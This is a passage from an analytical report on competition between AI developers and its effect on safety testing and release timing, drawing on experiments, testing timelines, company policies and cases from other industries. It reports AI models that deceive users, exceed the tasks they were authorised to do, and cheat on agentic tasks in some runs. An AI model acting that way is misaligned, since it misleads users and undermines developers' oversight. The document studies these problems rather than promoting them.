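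Cotra's simple model also implies that a rival with worse AI could keep up better than one might expect. If the rival's models multiplied labour by five and the leader's by ten, the rival would still find better methods about 71% as fast as the leader, provided both had the same computing power for experiments.

Faster research makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If the pace of research doubles, a 93-day lead amounts to 186 days of progress at the old pace. But the lead won't necessarily get longer if rivals speed up too.

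METR studied one company, so its findings cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling away from the others. The public record gives no clear sign that it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than DeepSeek-R1, and Mantell and Stewart found Google closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February. But developers' most capable models may be private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included recent internal models.

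A developer can use those models in its research without releasing them. If a lead compounds, the largest reward will go to whoever first builds a capable model and uses it internally. The pressure to move quickly would then fall most heavily on development and on safety checks before internal use. An early release would bring in money for chips, but it would also let rivals use the model and learn from it, so a developer that could afford to wait might prefer to keep its best model to itself.

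## Whether companies speed up when rivals do

Every model of a race assumes that a firm moves faster when it expects its rivals to do so. This is hard to confirm from sales figures and release dates, because if two companies buy AI in the same month, each may be reacting to the other, or both to a price cut. Economists have therefore told randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors use AI, then compared their plans with those of firms that were not told. These experiments concern adoption, because the firms buy AI rather than build it. They test for strategic complementarity, in which one firm's investment makes it worthwhile for others to invest more.

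### Telling firms about their competitors

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, placed such an experiment in a business survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. They analysed answers from 3,316 firms in twelve countries. More than half of the firms had fewer than 15 workers. A senior executive at each firm first guessed what share of similar firms (those of the same sector and size) had invested in AI by June 2025, giving one figure for the firm's own country and another for Germany, France and Italy combined. Half the executives, chosen at random, then heard the actual figures from an earlier round of the survey. Finally, all the executives predicted how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next twelve months and how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

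The executives had underestimated AI investment by an average of 14 percentage points in their own country and 7 points in the three large economies. Hearing the actual figures raised the share of domestic firms they expected to invest in AI from 23.6% to 27.9%. It also raised their own planned spending on AI to 10.13% of their firms' investment, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by firms that did not hear the figures. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference.

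These executives had been too relaxed about their rivals, so accurate information led their firms to plan to do more. In an assurance game, such information might instead calm a nervous firm. Baumann and colleagues suggest information campaigns as a cheap way to spread AI, but publishing the same figures would be counterproductive for a government that wanted slower adoption.

### Domestic and foreign rivals

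The firms heard the domestic and foreign figures together, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot show which figure mattered. Baumann and colleagues separated the figures' effects with a two-stage estimate. The first stage measures how much the information changed each belief, and the second measures how much a firm's plans changed as a result.

In a simple illustration of the method, two firms both underestimate domestic investment by 10 points. One hears the true figure and ends up 2 points too low, while the other hears nothing and stays 10 points too low. The information has raised the first firm's estimate by 8 points. If that firm also plans to put 6 points more of its investment into AI than the other does, each 1-point rise in its estimate raises its planned AI share by 6/8, or 0.75 points. The actual estimate combines comparisons like this across firms with errors of every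 size. It can separate the effects of beliefs about domestic and foreign investment because some firms were badly wrong about their own country and nearly right about the other three, and others were the reverse.

Firms raised their own planned AI share by 0.570 points for each extra percentage point of domestic peers they expected to invest. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224, which is not statistically different from zero. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.53 to 0.09, so a foreign effect anywhere near as large as the domestic one is very unlikely. The information raised the share of peers that firms expected to invest by 4.3 points for domestic peers and 3.3 points for foreign ones. Together with the two estimates, these changes imply an overall increase of 1.7 points in planned AI share (4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224), close to the actual increase of 1.8.

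In all twelve countries, firms believed on average that the three large economies were ahead of their own country, although firms in six of the twelve actually invested more than the average for those three. Learning how many foreign firms had invested did not change their plans. This counts against the idea that fear of foreign leaders drives adoption. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, who sell the same models worldwide and whose closest rival may be on another continent.

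### Robots but not AI

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey in early 2025. They asked each firm to estimate the share of similar companies that used robots, AI or both, then told half of the firms the true share. On average, firms had underestimated it by almost 25 percentage points. The information raised the proportion that planned to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%, but it had no significant effect on plans to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data (up 2.1 points), or generative AI, which produces text or images (down 0.2 points).

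In the two-stage estimate, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt advanced technology made the firm 0.704 percentage points more likely to plan on robots. With a response this strong, adoption could spread through an industry. Suppose a subsidy leads 1% of firms to buy robots, and every other firm notices and responds at this rate. Robot use would eventually rise by 3.4 percentage points, because 1 + 0.704 + 0.704² and so on adds up to 3.4. The real effect would probably be smaller or slower, since firms notice little of what their competitors do.

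Cullen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why firms responded with robots but not with AI. About half of the firms that heard nothing already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Many firms also used AI only experimentally, so news that a competitor had it may not have seemed urgent. Spending data support the second explanation. Firms that used robots extensively put a median of 15.5% of their investment into advanced technology, compared with 4% for extensive users of AI.

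The Italian and European experiments measured different things, which may explain their seemingly contradictory results. The Italian firms reported whether they would use AI at all, while the European firms reported how much they would spend on it. A company already experimenting with a chatbot would answer "yes" to the Italian question whether or not it heard about its rivals, but that news might still persuade it to spend more. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned any AI investment, they found no significant effect either.

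The Italian firms also received a single figure for robots and AI combined, which a manufacturer could easily have taken to be mostly about robots. The Italian estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a real response, of up to about 0.5 percentage points in the likelihood of using AI for each extra percentage point in the share of competitors adopting the technologies. The European estimate for the yes-or-no question was 0.54, with an even wider margin of error.

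### Keeping up or learning

A firm may invest more after hearing about its competitors because it fears losing customers, or because it concludes that AI must be useful if so many similar firms pay for it. The second reason is not racing, since even a monopolist could learn this way. In the two-firm example, the fear of losing customers corresponds to the loss from trailing, *b*, while learning changes what a firm thinks AI is worth to it whatever its rivals do.

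Baumann and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing firms that probably face strong domestic competition with firms that probably face less. If firms invest to keep up, the first group should respond more to news about domestic peers.

| Stronger domestic competition | Response per point | Weaker domestic competition | Response per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller firms | 0.835 | Larger firms | 0.430 |
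| Less concentrated markets | 0.803 | More concentrated markets | 0.418 |
| Products rarely traded abroad | 0.680 | Products often traded abroad | 0.465 |
| Firms that export little | 0.710 | Firms that export more | 0.490 |

All four comparisons point towards competition, but none is reliable. In each, the information moved at least one group's beliefs too weakly for a dependable two-stage estimate. Each difference is also smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

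In the Italian data, by contrast, the response for robots was slightly stronger in concentrated markets (0.734) than in less concentrated ones (0.567), and stronger among firms with high profit margins than among those with low ones. These differences are not significant either, but Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, because firms with little competition responded too.

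*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports a German experiment that gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's effect on productivity and about how many firms in their industry had adopted it. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business after learning of competitors' adoption. This looks like learning, since a firm that felt threatened would more likely have become more pessimistic. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, a competitive response that does not involve rushing or testing less.

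### From plans to purchases

The survey recorded executives' plans, not their spending, and even sincere plans can fail when costs rise or a manager changes jobs. Some executives may also have named a higher figure because the question seemed to invite one. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since it should also have made European firms respond to the foreign figure and Italian firms raise their plans for AI, and neither happened.

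Menkhoff followed firms for a year and found that the new beliefs made them more likely to adopt AI where the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. The Italian researchers also planned to ask some of their firms about AI use again after twelve months, according to the study's public registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*.

Even buying more AI doesn't show that a firm is deploying it less safely. A hospital that raises its AI budget after hearing about other hospitals might spend the extra money on a more careful trial. The European and Italian studies measured planned use and investment, not whether firms skipped tests or weakened safeguards. Their results show that a firm's plans for AI can depend on its rivals, which is only the first step in the argument that competition makes deployment less safe.

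These firms were also not frontier developers deciding when to release a model, but their behaviour could still affect developers indirectly. If buyers copy one another, their orders may arrive around the same time, and a developer that releases a few weeks late could miss many customers at once, which would increase its loss from trailing rivals.

### A race with safe and unsafe steps

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 people played in pairs, each as the head of an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either a safe step, which moved the company forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and earned slightly more money. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won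 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had taken unsafe steps half the time faced a 30% chance of a setback.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play safe | Expected points each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe steps that people chose |
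|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The points are calculated from the rules, assuming a race lasts the expected nine rounds. In the two riskier groups, players chose unsafe steps more than half the time, even though they would have done far better if both had always played safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played.

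The rules help explain why the higher risk made no difference. Unsafe steps are longer, so a player wins by taking just one more of them than the rival. A penalty that grows in proportion to the number of unsafe steps does little to deter the first one when that step is enough to win. Against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe step in nine rounds raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 103 if the maximum risk is 60%, and to 99 if it is 90%.

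The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose unsafe steps more often, but their backgrounds also differed. About 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in play was not statistically significant in a model that accounted for nationality and other personal traits.

When the results didn't support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Any pattern found this way needs a new experiment to confirm it, because a search through enough patterns will turn up some by chance. In the clearest one, the odds of a player taking an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just taken one, according to one version of their model. A player who would otherwise take an unsafe step half the time would then do so about 70% of the time. Fear of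 missing out could explain this pattern, but so could retaliation or imitation. The link was about half as strong, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the kind of analysis the researchers had planned in advance. That kind of analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to take unsafe steps is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to take an unsafe step next, but this result was significant only when the model included each player's first move. If a player's own last step had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to take another.

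Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how many unsafe steps people would have taken without one. The instructions also told all players that they were competing for "technological supremacy". This wording might itself encourage racing, but no group read a more neutral description for comparison. An unsafe step could ruin only the player who took it, whereas a rushed AI product can harm people who had no say in its release. Players also had only two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake, so their choices are a rough guide to how the managers of an AI company would behave.

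### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe steps ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The human players' share was 56%. The opponent's last move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 would do, as it did for people, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play.

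A model can produce plausible moves without tracking how they change the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they presented the same rules through different stories, its share of unsafe steps varied from zero to about a third. Telling models to be more or less willing to take risks changed the share by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. Because the models' choices are so sensitive to wording, they are poor evidence of how companies would respond to the same incentives.

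## How AI developers have timed and tested their releases

The experiments on adoption do not show whether developers themselves hurry because of their rivals. The public record of releases is better evidence, but a hurried release is a sign of a race only if a rival caused the hurry. A developer may also shorten a test because software now does part of the work, or delay a model because the model is bad.

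### Time for testing

In the best-known report of hurried testing, published by the Financial Times on April 11, 2025, eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days to assess new models and that the tests had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Chivers (2025) writes in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. All three articles retell the same story, so they count as one piece of evidence. They attribute the hurry to general competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, not to any particular release.

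Developers and evaluators have published some testing times. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results. The table gives a selection, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
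|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
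| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's work on OpenAI models allows the fairest comparison over time, because the evaluator and the developer stay the same. METR had about a week for each of the two models released before the Financial Times story and two to three weeks for each of the three released after it, so its testing time did not steadily decline. GPT-4 is also a doubtful baseline for measuring a decline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but never disclosed how long they had access to the model.

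Anthropic, like OpenAI, left little time for testing when it released Claude Opus 4.6. It gave Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, a first version twelve days before launch. Apollo decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators given three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up having tested something different from what users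 get.

Twenty business days are four weeks, or 30% of a 93-day lead, so a developer with close rivals has a motive to allow less time for testing. Automation is another explanation for shorter tests, because it can make a one-week test as informative as an older one-month test. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests, which OpenAI said it needed because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. But automation does not explain why OpenAI's own testers complained or why Apollo ran out of time.

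Some safety reports came late or not at all. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Google, which had called the model experimental, published the card about three weeks after the release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. A missing report does not prove that the developer skipped the tests, and neither company mentioned a rival in its explanation. In both cases, the developer's decision about when or whether to publish a report depended on how it classified its own model.

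Developers can schedule testing independently of a launch date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. When the testing window is fixed like this, a developer gains no head start by cutting the evaluators' time.

### OpenAI's code red

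The clearest case of a frontier developer reacting to a rival is from December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on November 18. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on December 1 and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) linked the code red to Gemini 3 and noted that Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier.

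SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) lists the memo's goals as faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation. Altman delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents to free up people and computing power. The code red therefore sped up work on the chatbot but slowed work on agents, which can arguably do more damage than a faster chatbot because they act on a user's behalf.

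It is harder to say whether any model came out sooner because of the memo. PPC Land reports that OpenAI already planned to release a new reasoning model the following week, so most of the work on it came before the memo. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, telling a conference a week after the memo that the company was starting to push on the rate of improvement in certain areas, and promising a series of releases. His remarks suggest that OpenAI was racing to improve its product, but not necessarily that it was testing it less.

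Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released. OpenAI was therefore responding at least partly to a rival that had been gaining on it for months. Its executives behaved as though the loss from trailing (*b* in the two-firm example) was large, even though the OpenRouter data suggest that customers rarely leave in the first weeks after a rival's release.

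One account does connect the code red with weaker caution. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) writes that employees asked for delays and management overruled them. This would be strong evidence if confirmed, but Qi does not identify the employees, the model or the original source.

### What release dates reveal

Qi's main contribution is a model of release timing that adds safety to Fudenberg and Tirole's pre-emption game. In it, an AI model becomes better and safer the longer its developer works on it, with diminishing returns, but whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market. If that share is 70%, a developer without rivals would release at date 2.40 (in arbitrary units), when its model has reached 91% of its potential quality. With one rival, pre-emption brings the release forward to 0.38, when the model has reached only 32%.

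Qi expects rivals to release models at almost the same time and cites November 2025 as the most striking confirmation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on November 12, xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Qi gives the period as six days, but the first and last releases were twelve days apart.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the cluster. If four developers each released a major model every three months on unrelated schedules, all four releases would fall within twelve days of one another only about once in 27 years. But a common cause could produce the same cluster without any race. All four companies face the same end-of-year budgets and receive new generations of chips at about the same time.

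The testing dates are also evidence against the idea that each launch simply triggered the next. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same OpenAI family, on November 4, and UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13. Both companies were therefore well into preparing their releases before Google launched Gemini 3. They were not reacting to its launch, though they could have heard that it was coming and planned around it.

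Qi's equations don't imply that releases will cluster either, so a cluster of releases is a poor test of that theory. If one firm releases at time 0.38, a rival earns 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and taking the remaining 30% of the market. Because the rival does better by waiting, the model implies an early leader and a much later follower.

The intervals between releases are also hard to interpret. Qi notes that GPT-3.5 came 29 months after GPT-3 but GPT-4 came only four months after GPT-3.5, and attributes the change to competition. But GPT-4o, the next model in miclchen's list, came 14 months after GPT-4, while several rivals were catching up. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the OpenAI models in that list are two to five months apart, with no clear trend. The list leaves out models without a published testing time, and counting every small update would give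 shorter gaps.

Releases became more frequent than they were in the early 2020s. Competition may be part of the reason, but technology is too, because a developer that can improve a model without training a new one from scratch has more to release, even if it has no rivals.

### Safety policies that mention competitors

Developers have also stated in advance, in their company policies, how they would respond to a rival. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement.

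OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than the sentence suggests. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It can then relax its own safeguards in that area only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

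If three developers have safeguards of strength 10, 8 and 3, a clause like this would let the first two drop to just above 3 but no further. One careless company could therefore lead the others to weaken their safeguards a lot, although they could not keep undercutting one another. The condition about overall risk limits the drop further. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals everything they need, a second one adds little risk, but if the rival's model is slightly weaker or harder to obtain, relaxing the safeguards on a better one could add a lot.

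When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework also has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. A rival's conduct could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any formal adjustment, and the framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

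Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew the commitment in its original 2023 policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

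Anthropic attributes the revision to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). Qi treats the revision as direct confirmation that voluntary restraint collapses under competition.

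In the policy, Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which fits the assurance game at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons unrelated to speed: tests could not settle whether models had crossed its danger thresholds, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and the highest level of security might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it had implemented its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, so the old promise does not seem to have been holding back a finished model.

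An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if it has not yet made that case but has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but not necessarily a delay.

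The competitor appendix was still in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It contains no promise to delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation that theories of racing address. The condition for joint restraint is also hard to meet, because a single secretive competitor could prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all of them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but rivals can rely on that freedom much less than on a promise.

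### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI found it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before its public release.

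Landolt and colleagues model why such a head start helps. An attacker needs only to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, and then wait for users to install it. AI speeds up that last step very little.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs 40 days to develop an attack with the old model and 10 with the new one. A defender needs 20 days to produce a repair with the old model and 5 with the new one, and users then take 60 days to install it. If both sides have the old model, users are exposed for 40 days, from day 40 to day 80. If both have the new model, users are exposed for 55 days, from day 10 to day 65. If only the defender has the new model, users are exposed for 25 days, from day 40 to day 65.

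In Landolt and colleagues' model, a restricted early release is best for both the defender and the developer. The result for the developer follows partly from their assumption that its payoff includes the defender's welfare. They also include only one developer, so no rival can take its customers while it waits. Their estimates of AI abilities came from a panel of language models.

Safety is a plausible reason for Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but it is not the only one. A company short of chips might limit access to an expensive model, and announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public is powerful advertising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports the safety explanation. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit security flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The choice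 of recipients also suggests that a chip shortage was not the whole reason, since a shortage would have favoured whoever paid most. Poor performance does not explain the restriction, and no American law required it.

The delay was short, and in June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A developer seven months ahead of the trend in one ability also gives up little by waiting two months. In Qi's model, as in several others, a firm with a big lead takes its time. The Mythos delay therefore shows that a leader can hold back without losing much, but a developer's restraint would face a harder test if a rival were level with it.

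### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

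At the time, OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra was only level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI did not release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November. It therefore accepted the risk of falling behind in a close contest, which a firm would not do if *a* and *b* always exceeded the cost of rushing, *L*.

But *L* may have been unusually high. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, and companies that gave it access to their files would soon have complained. Regulation and publicity may have mattered too, since the news broke the day before leading AI companies signed the White House accord on safety. A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI launched a successor soon afterwards. If GPT-6.2 was due in November anyway, OpenAI gave up one version in a series and perhaps a month of sales.

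In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelved model makes this claim more believable than a general assurance would be. But OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, and "slower" could mean three days or three months. Comparing each model's planned and actual release dates would show whether releases slowed and by how much.

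### Do developers sink to the same level?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates differed greatly between models. If developers were racing to the bottom, their models might all be about equally unsafe, because each company would match its rivals' safety cuts.

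| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The three leading developers compete most closely, yet their best models all cheat in fewer than one run in ten. This is hard to reconcile with a race in which every leading company gives up on reliability to save time.

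This evidence is easier to reconcile with a race that affects only some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a coding agent fakes a result, so a developer can win business by preventing it, much as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies. But they would not notice a weak safeguard against biological weapons, so low cheating rates provide little evidence about faults of that kind.

The spread also reflects more than how careful each company is, since the cheating rates of Google's own two models differ by a factor of nearly eight. A test for a race to the bottom should compare what each developer did with what it would have done without rivals. All five models might have cheated less if their makers had spent another month on them. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could be due to the extra time OpenAI took, but measuring that benefit would require a score for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same scenarios.

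### What the public cases leave out

These cases are a selected sample. The public hears of a shortened test when an unhappy employee talks to a reporter, and of a delay when the company chooses to explain it or has already promised a date. The public doesn't hear when a developer quietly adds two weeks of testing or drops a test that outsiders didn't know about.

Counting public cases cannot show whether developers more often shorten tests because of rivals or lengthen them because of safety concerns, since one kind of case may become public more often than the other. Suppose developers did each 20 times. If half of the shortened tests leaked and one in ten of the lengthened ones became public, outsiders would see ten cases of racing and two of restraint. If strict confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet while companies advertised their caution, outsiders would see more restraint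 than racing.

To measure how a rival's release affects a developer's timing and testing, researchers would need to know what the developer had planned. They could record the planned release date and hours of testing for each unfinished model, then see what changed after a rival's unexpected release. The release would need to be unexpected because a developer that saw it coming would already have changed its plans. It would also help to compare these models with models for a different market that the rival's product does not threaten. If the threatened models came out nine days early and the others two days early, the rival's release would account for about seven of the nine days.

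Researchers would take too long to measure how a rival's surprise affects release timing if they used release dates alone. If releases typically miss their planned dates by three weeks in either direction, researchers would need about 280 releases to detect a one-week effect reliably, half of them after such a surprise. Four developers that each released a model every quarter would take more than 17 years to produce that many.

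Changes to the tests would be more informative than changes to the launch date, since a developer can launch a week earlier than planned without dropping any tests. The most useful records would show which tests a company cancelled, who asked for more time, and what reason managers gave for refusing. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect these records.

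## What competition and oversight did in other industries

The public record of AI releases is too thin to show how much competition affects safety. Some other industries have decades of records and better measures of quality. They also differ from one another in how much there is to gain from finishing first and in who can check the work, so comparing them helps show when competition leads to haste and whether oversight can prevent it.

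### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. Journals require each team to upload its result to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records standard measures of how well the result fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition leads to worse science.

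Their theory resembles the models of pre-emption. A scientist can improve a protein structure by working on it longer, but another team may publish first. Important proteins attract the most rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush the structures that matter most.

Hill and Stein could not observe how threatened each scientist felt, so they estimated how promising each protein looked before the work began. They did this by predicting its citations from features such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a fall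 of that size takes a structure from median quality to about the 24th percentile. Quality also fell when Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins does not fully explain the drop.

Difficulty does not appear to explain most of the fall in quality for promising proteins. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which predicts difficulty, the estimated fall shrank by only a tenth. They also compared structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible, with other scientists. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the others, so they had much less reason to fear losing a race. If difficulty explained the low scores, the groups' quality should have fallen just as much for promising proteins, but it did not.

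| Change from the 10th to the 90th percentile | Time taken | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| University and industry scientists | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

The table applies Hill and Stein's estimates to the two percentiles. The structural-genomics groups spent longer on promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a low estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

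They also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told each biologist that another team was either very likely (above 90%) or very unlikely (below 10%) to be working on it. Those who expected a rival planned to submit their paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly less checking. Their score across six kinds of quality control was 3.4% lower, and their scores for repeating the main experiment or running extra ones were 5% to 10% lower.

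The experiments on AI adoption measured only whether firms planned to invest more. This experiment shows that the belief in a rival alone can make people plan to work faster and check less. However, the scientists were answering about an imaginary project, and they may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Hill and Stein asked thousands of researchers in other sciences, from ecology to optics, the same questions, and in every field those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner.

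### The fear of coming second

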